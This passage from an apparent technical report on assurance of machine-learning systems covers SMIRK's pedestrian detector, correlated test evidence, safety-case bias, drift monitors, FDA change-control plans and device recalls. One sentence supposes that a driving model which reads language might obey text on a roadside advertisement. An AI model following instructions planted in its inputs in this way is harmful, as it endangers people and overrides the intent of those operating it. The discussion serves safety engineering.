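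The likely reason is that all three figures in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector treated work clothes as unfamiliar. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistaken rejection could prevent it from braking for that person at all. SMIRK braked in all four system scenarios with the construction worker, but four scenarios are too few to rule out this failure.

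Borg and colleagues looked more closely at children instead, because children accounted for the most misses overall. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover. Within 50 metres, the system missed children in 249 pictures, about a tenth of the number for the construction worker.

The anomaly detector is an example of Burton's third category, and it must be measured on both the false detections it removes and the pedestrians it rejects. It removed 93% of the false detections within 80 metres, but the pedestrians it rejected count against that result. The team could find this fault without an explanation method by comparing the misses for each figure. A heatmap might then help confirm whether the clothing was the cause.

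An assessor should also check how much of the evidence comes from the same source. The SMIRK safety case includes data checks, an internal test, an independent verification and system tests, but all of them use images from the same simulator. If its pedestrians are easier to see than real ones, the results will all be too optimistic. The 208,884 verification images also show only three different people in total.

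### Two tests with the same flaw

Common sources can be much harder to notice than a single simulator. Suppose two companies test the pedestrian detector in rain. They use different cameras, cities and staff, and each reports that the detector found 99.95% of pedestrians. The safety case presents the reports as two independent confirmations that the detector meets the 99.9% requirement.

Both companies bought their labels from the same supplier. The supplier's program draws boxes around people, and its staff correct the boxes. The program misses people whose umbrellas cover their heads, and the staff rarely add them. The detector often misses the same people, but neither test counts this as an error because those people aren't labelled.

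If these people make up 2% of pedestrians in rain and the detector misses 30% of them, its true miss rate is

0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 0.65%

The detector therefore finds only about 99.35% of pedestrians and misses more than six times as many as the requirement allows.

An assessor can calculate how much a possible common flaw should reduce her confidence. Suppose she starts with even odds that the detector is good enough. A good detector has a 95% chance of passing each of two tests, and a bad one has a 10% chance. If the tests are independent, a good detector passes both tests 90.25% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Two passes therefore raise the odds that the detector is good to about 90 to 1, or about 99% confidence.

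Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the labels have a flaw that lets any detector pass. The probability that a bad detector passes both tests rises from 1% to

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

The odds fall to about 15 to 1, and her confidence falls to 94%. The chance that the detector is bad despite passing twice is more than five times as high as before. As with a simulator that may miss a whole class of failures, more tests with the same labels could never raise her confidence much above 95%.

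To find such a flaw, the assessor can list the data, labels, tools and people behind each item. The AMLAS data generation log should contain much of this information. Anything listed for both items needs a separate check. Here, the team could have different people label 1,000 of the pedestrians without seeing the supplier's boxes. They would probably find about 20 whom the supplier had missed.

### Whether safety cases mislead their authors

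In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's recent safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people who prepared it missed the danger, and left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

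Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

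The review of SMIRK gives some support to Leveson's worry. The SMIRK team openly published the figures on the construction worker, but its argument did not address them because it claimed only that the model met its overall limits. The model met those limits, apart from the one the team had misquoted. A reviewer assigned to look for people whom the anomaly detector wrongly rejects would probably have noticed the construction worker quickly.

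Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was a bad one. Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer and calling them "risk cases", rather than abolishing them. Others have tried to build Leveson's advice into the method. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the reasons to doubt each part of an argument and gain confidence as they remove them. A doubt may concern the claim (someone has seen the detector miss a person in a wheelchair), the evidence (the labels may be wrong) or the reasoning (a test in one city may not apply to another).

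In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call such doubts defeaters, and want the people writing a safety case to search for, record and answer them. They also want assessors to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. In the umbrella example, an assessor who asked this would have considered how a bad detector could pass both tests.

There is little empirical evidence on whether any of this makes systems safer. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the benefits of such cases. That was useful, but it can't replace a comparison of similar projects with and without them. In the same year, Graydon and Holloway examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that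 their inventors usually supported them with a single favourable example. (The calculation about the umbrellas should therefore be read as an illustration of how common flaws reduce confidence, not as a way to certify a car.)

Gohar and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could suggest both known and new defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, for two systems. This is encouraging, but the study did not measure whether the suggestions led to safer products. It still seems sensible to have someone look for defeaters, because the search takes little effort compared with the rest of the work, and finding a real one helps whether or not the method works on average.

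### Driving models that combine vision and language

Some newer driving models take camera images and written instructions, and produce a description of the scene and a driving decision. Developers usually build them from a general model that another company trained on huge collections of images and text. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional models and not for generative ones such as large language models, so a developer who fills in its patterns for one of these driving models will run into difficulties.

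*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why conventional safety cases are difficult to apply to generative models. The reasons concern AI systems in general, but each applies to driving.

An AMLAS argument starts from known requirements and works down. For the pedestrian detector, these requirements concern the boxes it draws around people. But developers discover many of a generative model's abilities and faults only after training. For example, a driving model that understands language might obey the words on a roadside advertisement, and nobody would have written a requirement about this before seeing it happen. The team would have to add claims to the argument as it discovered new behaviour, and could never be sure it had found everything.

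There is often no agreed right answer to test against. A test picture either contains a pedestrian or it doesn't, but two good drivers may disagree about whether to slow down for a child standing near the kerb. Lee and colleagues report that developers often rely on comparisons instead, such as a claim that the new system is no worse than the existing one, even though nobody formally certified the existing one. Such a claim can also hide a change in who is at risk. If the old system missed 10 drivers of stopped cars and no cyclists in a test, and the new one missed 4 drivers and 4 cyclists, the new one made fewer errors but shifted some of the risk to cyclists.

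The carmaker may not control the model, and the supplier may change it without notice. The carmaker can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy on the car's own computer, but it still won't have the records of the original training data that the third stage of AMLAS requires.

The model's descriptions of its decisions make the safety argument look stronger than it is, because they are also outputs of the model and may be unfaithful in the same way as a heatmap. If the model writes "slowing for the cyclist" and the car slows down, an assessor may accept the sentence as evidence that the cyclist was the cause. The team could test this by removing the cyclist from the scene and checking whether the car still slows down.

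Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for these problems, including one for claims that rest on comparisons and one for models that change. They demonstrate their approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where a mistake can be unfair or expensive but is unlikely to kill anyone. A developer of a driving model could use the templates to organise an argument, but would still have to find evidence strong enough for a system whose mistakes can kill people.

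## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The evidence in a safety case applies to a particular model, with particular sensors, in the conditions the team knew about when it ran the tests. All of these can change after release. Engineers use the term drift when the inputs, or the correct answers to them, move away from those in the test data. Even if the model has not changed, the error rate measured in testing then becomes a poor guide to its current performance.

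### Which evidence each change puts in doubt

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in patients, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes of drift in medical models. Some of these changes happen suddenly. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital switching from 1.5-tesla MRI scanners to 3-tesla ones, which have stronger magnets and produce different images.

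A model's alarms can also become less reliable because a disease has become rarer among the patients it examines. Suppose a model finds 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If one patient in ten has a tumour, half of its alarms are correct. If the hospital starts screening everybody and only one patient in 100 has a tumour, about one alarm in 12 is correct.

For the pedestrian detector, the changes might be:

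| Change | Example | Evidence in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New things in the environment | Electric scooters become common | Operational design domain, data coverage, test results |
| Conditions become more or less frequent | The maker starts selling the car in a rainier country | Average scores, though scores for each condition may still hold |
| New sensor | A camera with a different lens | Data requirements, robustness tests, monitor thresholds, tests on the target computer |
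| Users change their habits | Drivers stop watching the road | Hazard assessment, assurance level, trials with users |
| New model | The team retrains on more pictures | Test results, proofs, explanations, comparison with the converted version |

The team can look up which evidence a change affects only if someone knows about the change. A carmaker knows when it has bought a different camera, but nobody tells it when drivers start reading their phones.

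### Monitors

The simplest monitor checks whether the inputs lie inside the operational design domain. The landing network's domain covers pictures with a brightness between 30 and 140, so a few lines of ordinary code can switch off the guidance when the brightness is outside that range. Engineers can trace and test this code in the usual way. The code cannot detect conditions that nobody has expressed as a number, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

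A detector of unfamiliar inputs might measure how far the network's activations for a new picture lie from those for the training pictures, and raise an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. However, the model may still handle an unfamiliar input correctly. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected a construction worker whom the pedestrian network had nearly always recognised.

The threshold is hard to choose when unsafe inputs are rare. Suppose a fleet of cars drives for a million minutes and the pedestrian detector is unreliable in 100 of them. A monitor scores each minute. Scores for safe minutes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for unsafe minutes have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation.

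| Alarm above | Unsafe minutes caught | Unsafe minutes missed | False alarms | Driving time per false alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 158,600 | 6 minutes | 0.06% |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 22,700 | 44 minutes | 0.4% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1,350 | 12 hours | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 32 | 530 hours | 33% |

With a threshold of 2, the monitor catches 84% of unsafe minutes and raises an alarm in 2.3% of safe ones. Because there are 10,000 safe minutes for every unsafe one, drivers get about 270 false alarms for each real one and will probably learn to ignore the alarms. With a threshold of 4, drivers might take the alarms seriously, but the monitor misses most unsafe minutes.

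The right threshold depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. A false alarm every 44 minutes may be tolerable if the car only slows down a little, but each one is a hazard if the car stops in traffic.

A better monitor would miss fewer unsafe minutes for the same number of false alarms. If it could average four independent readings in each minute, the spread of the scores would halve, and a threshold of 2 would miss about 2 unsafe minutes and give about 32 false alarms. Successive pictures from one camera are not independent, so adding a different kind of sensor would probably help more. The team has to use unsafe inputs it has already collected to estimate how often the monitor will miss an alarm, and the monitor may miss a larger share of other unsafe inputs.

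Neither kind of input check can detect that the right answers have changed, for example because doctors have adopted a new definition of a disease. Somebody has to compare the model's outputs with the right answers, which may take days to emerge for an infection and years for a missed tumour. In the meantime, *TRIAGE* recommends watching for shifts in the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence, and revalidating the model periodically on new patients. It also recommends doing this separately for each subgroup.

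Some errors go unnoticed after release unless someone checks for them. If a model reports normal chest X-rays on its own, radiologists no longer read them, so the hospital loses its usual audits of disagreements between radiologists and the model. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays* suggests that radiologists read a random selection. This detects large failures much sooner than small ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays the model reports as normal is actually abnormal, and that rate then doubles. A hospital that checks 500 a month would expect to find one error every two months before the change and one a month after it. It would need to check about 9,000 X-rays, over 18 months, for an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart.

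*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* advises manufacturers to set the measures, subgroups, minimum sample sizes and thresholds for action in advance, and to review routine results monthly. For a rare error, a month's data may fall far short of the minimum sample size.

The records kept for crash investigators should include the inputs and outputs, the monitor's scores and the hash of the model file, so that investigators can rerun the same version on the same pictures. If the car stores data only when an alarm sounds, the team will learn about false alarms but not about missed alarms, so the car should also save a random sample of uneventful driving.

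### Approving an update: the FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specific changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

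One hypothetical example in the guidance is an intensive care alarm. A model analyses signals such as blood pressure and the heart's electrical activity, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. It must show that false alarms fall significantly and that the share of unstable episodes the model detects does not fall by more than a stated margin.

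The guidance uses letters instead of figures. Suppose the original model finds 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on 1,000 new episodes. The original finds 900, including 25 that the retrained model misses, and the retrained model finds 895, including 20 that the original misses. The measured loss is 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8. Even a loss of 1.8 points is within the margin, so the retrained model passes this part of the test.

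Suppose there are only 100 episodes, and the original model finds 3 that the new model misses, while the new model finds 2 that the original misses. The interval then runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 3.4, so the new model fails even though it may be just as good. This gives the manufacturer a reason to collect enough data.

In this example, each update is compared with the original device rather than the latest version. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each update could lose 3 percentage points against the one before, five updates could reduce the share of episodes found from 90% to 75%.

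If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application. It updates the labelling, tells users and records the change in its quality system. The guidance also suggests considering when to return devices to an earlier version.

In a second scenario, the retrained model finds as many episodes and gives as many false alarms as before, but turns out to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new review, because the plan included neither the claim nor a method of testing it. In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that its plan allows, but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in the protocol. This also requires a new review.

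The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit what they can change. But in November 2024 an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any device that adapts by itself, Healthcare Dive reported. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

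*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) included such a plan. Fifteen of those 28 were in radiology.

### A real update under such a plan

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system falls back on version 1 if these data are missing.

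*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a diagnostic system on the same 300 patients. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and version 1 found 34. Version 2 correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188 for version 1. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of sick patients found ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed.

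This is fair evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but the test was lenient. A loss of 10 points would have meant missing about 8 of the 34 patients whom version 1 found. The protocol also tied the margin to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1. A smaller original study would have had a wider interval and so allowed a larger loss.

The test used the same patients whose scans had supported the authorisation of version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison more precise, but hospitals collected the data between 2005 and 2018, so the test gives little evidence of how well either version works with today's scanners and patients. IMVARIA staff co-wrote the paper, so an independent test on recent patients would be more convincing.

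### Aviation and cars

EASA's proposals allow less freedom, since each retrained version has to go through the documented change process. Under the existing European rules for aircraft, a suitably approved company can usually sign off a minor change itself, while EASA generally has to approve a major one. Retraining a safety-related detector would be hard to class as minor, since it can change the detector's output for any image. EASA also advises aviation authorities to ask, in early discussions, how an organisation will detect and manage declining performance, drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions do not set limits.

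For cars, UN Regulation 156, which the European Union applies, requires manufacturers to run a management system for software updates. They must check whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if it does, return to the approval authority. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they can release an update without prior approval, but the regulator can order a recall afterwards.

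In December 2023, two Waymo driverless cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while another vehicle was towing it at an unusual angle. Both cars ran the same software and misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo updated its fleet within weeks and filed a recall in February 2024. Fast updates are valuable here because every car in the fleet has the fault, but a bad update would spread just as quickly.

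### Revising confidence from runtime data

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, connects monitoring to the safety case by having developers attach safety performance indicators to the safety case's claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a reading on the wrong side of the threshold is evidence against that claim.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to turn such readings into a running measure of confidence. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

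belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no observations, the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

The test case was a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks in CARLA, a driving simulator. In tests before the simulated drive, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001 for the claim about its performance. The researchers then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data.

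During the drive, a monitor counted a picture as a violation if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten pictures, the monitor calculated an opinion from the number of violations. The method first adds this evidence to the opinion about the claim, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations.

Herd and colleagues add the second step because ordinary counting reacts too slowly. Leaving aside the added uncertainty, if two of the ten pictures are violations, counting them lowers the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because there are 2,440 earlier observations. The disbelief from the monitor alone is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the second step moves that share of the belief, the belief falls to about 0.80.

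In one simulated scene, the network missed several cones, probably because they blocked one another from view. Belief in the claim dropped, then slowly recovered. During a period without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. In a short night scene, much of the uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence.

The method can warn of a problem with a particular claim, but its output is not the probability that the claim is true. In the calculation above, two bad pictures have the same effect on disbelief as roughly 490 ordinary failures. The threshold can also hide a serious decline. If the network missed four of every ten cones in every picture, no picture would count as a violation and belief in its performance would rise.

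The monitor also used the true position of every cone, which the simulator supplied. A real car doesn't have this information, so its monitor would have to rely on other signals, such as a disagreement with radar or a cone that appears suddenly at close range. Herd and colleagues also assume that successive groups of ten pictures are independent, although the same hidden cones may affect several groups in a row. They plan to relax this assumption.

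### How often anyone monitors deployed models

Medicine has the best data on monitoring in practice. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used a survey by the American Hospital Association. According to its figures for 2024, as reported by Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

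*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* puts the last figure at only 58.1% for the same year. The two studies may differ in how they count hospitals that monitor only some of their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most of the hospitals in the 58.1% did not monitor continuously for drift. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that it monitors its models even if it has checked them only once.

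Many medical device manufacturers do not seem to monitor their products adequately after release. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI tools for healthcare came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. European law requires every medical device manufacturer to have a surveillance system, as *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* explains. But according to *Navigating uncharted waters*, Dutch inspectors visited 13 manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and found the monitoring insufficient at all of them. Nearly half had no plan. These companies may not all have made AI devices, and inspectors may have chosen ones they already had doubts about.

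Doctors who use a model cannot easily notice when its performance declines. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that they see alerts one patient at a time, which helps explain how hospitals could use the Epic sepsis model without realising how poorly it performed.

### What monitoring and recalls have found

Monitoring a model after release can show that its performance changes fairly little. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose area under the curve averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use and varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Some of that variation may be due to chance.

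More serious problems can lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer withdraws or corrects a product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

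Faults found so soon were probably present at release, so better evidence beforehand might have caught them. The study supports this, since devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Other differences between the devices could still explain part of the link.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link between clinical evidence and recalls was much less certain in a statistical model that also accounted for other characteristics.

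The most common problem among the recalled devices was how people used them. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in a setting other than the one its developers had in mind. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, so the manufacturer needs to monitor both the device's outputs and where and how people use it.

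Recalls probably miss most drift. *The lucent yet opaque challenge* notes that current surveillance concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. A model that gradually finds fewer tumours may cause no incident that anyone connects with it. Incident reports were a poor source of warning even for the devices that manufacturers recalled. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.
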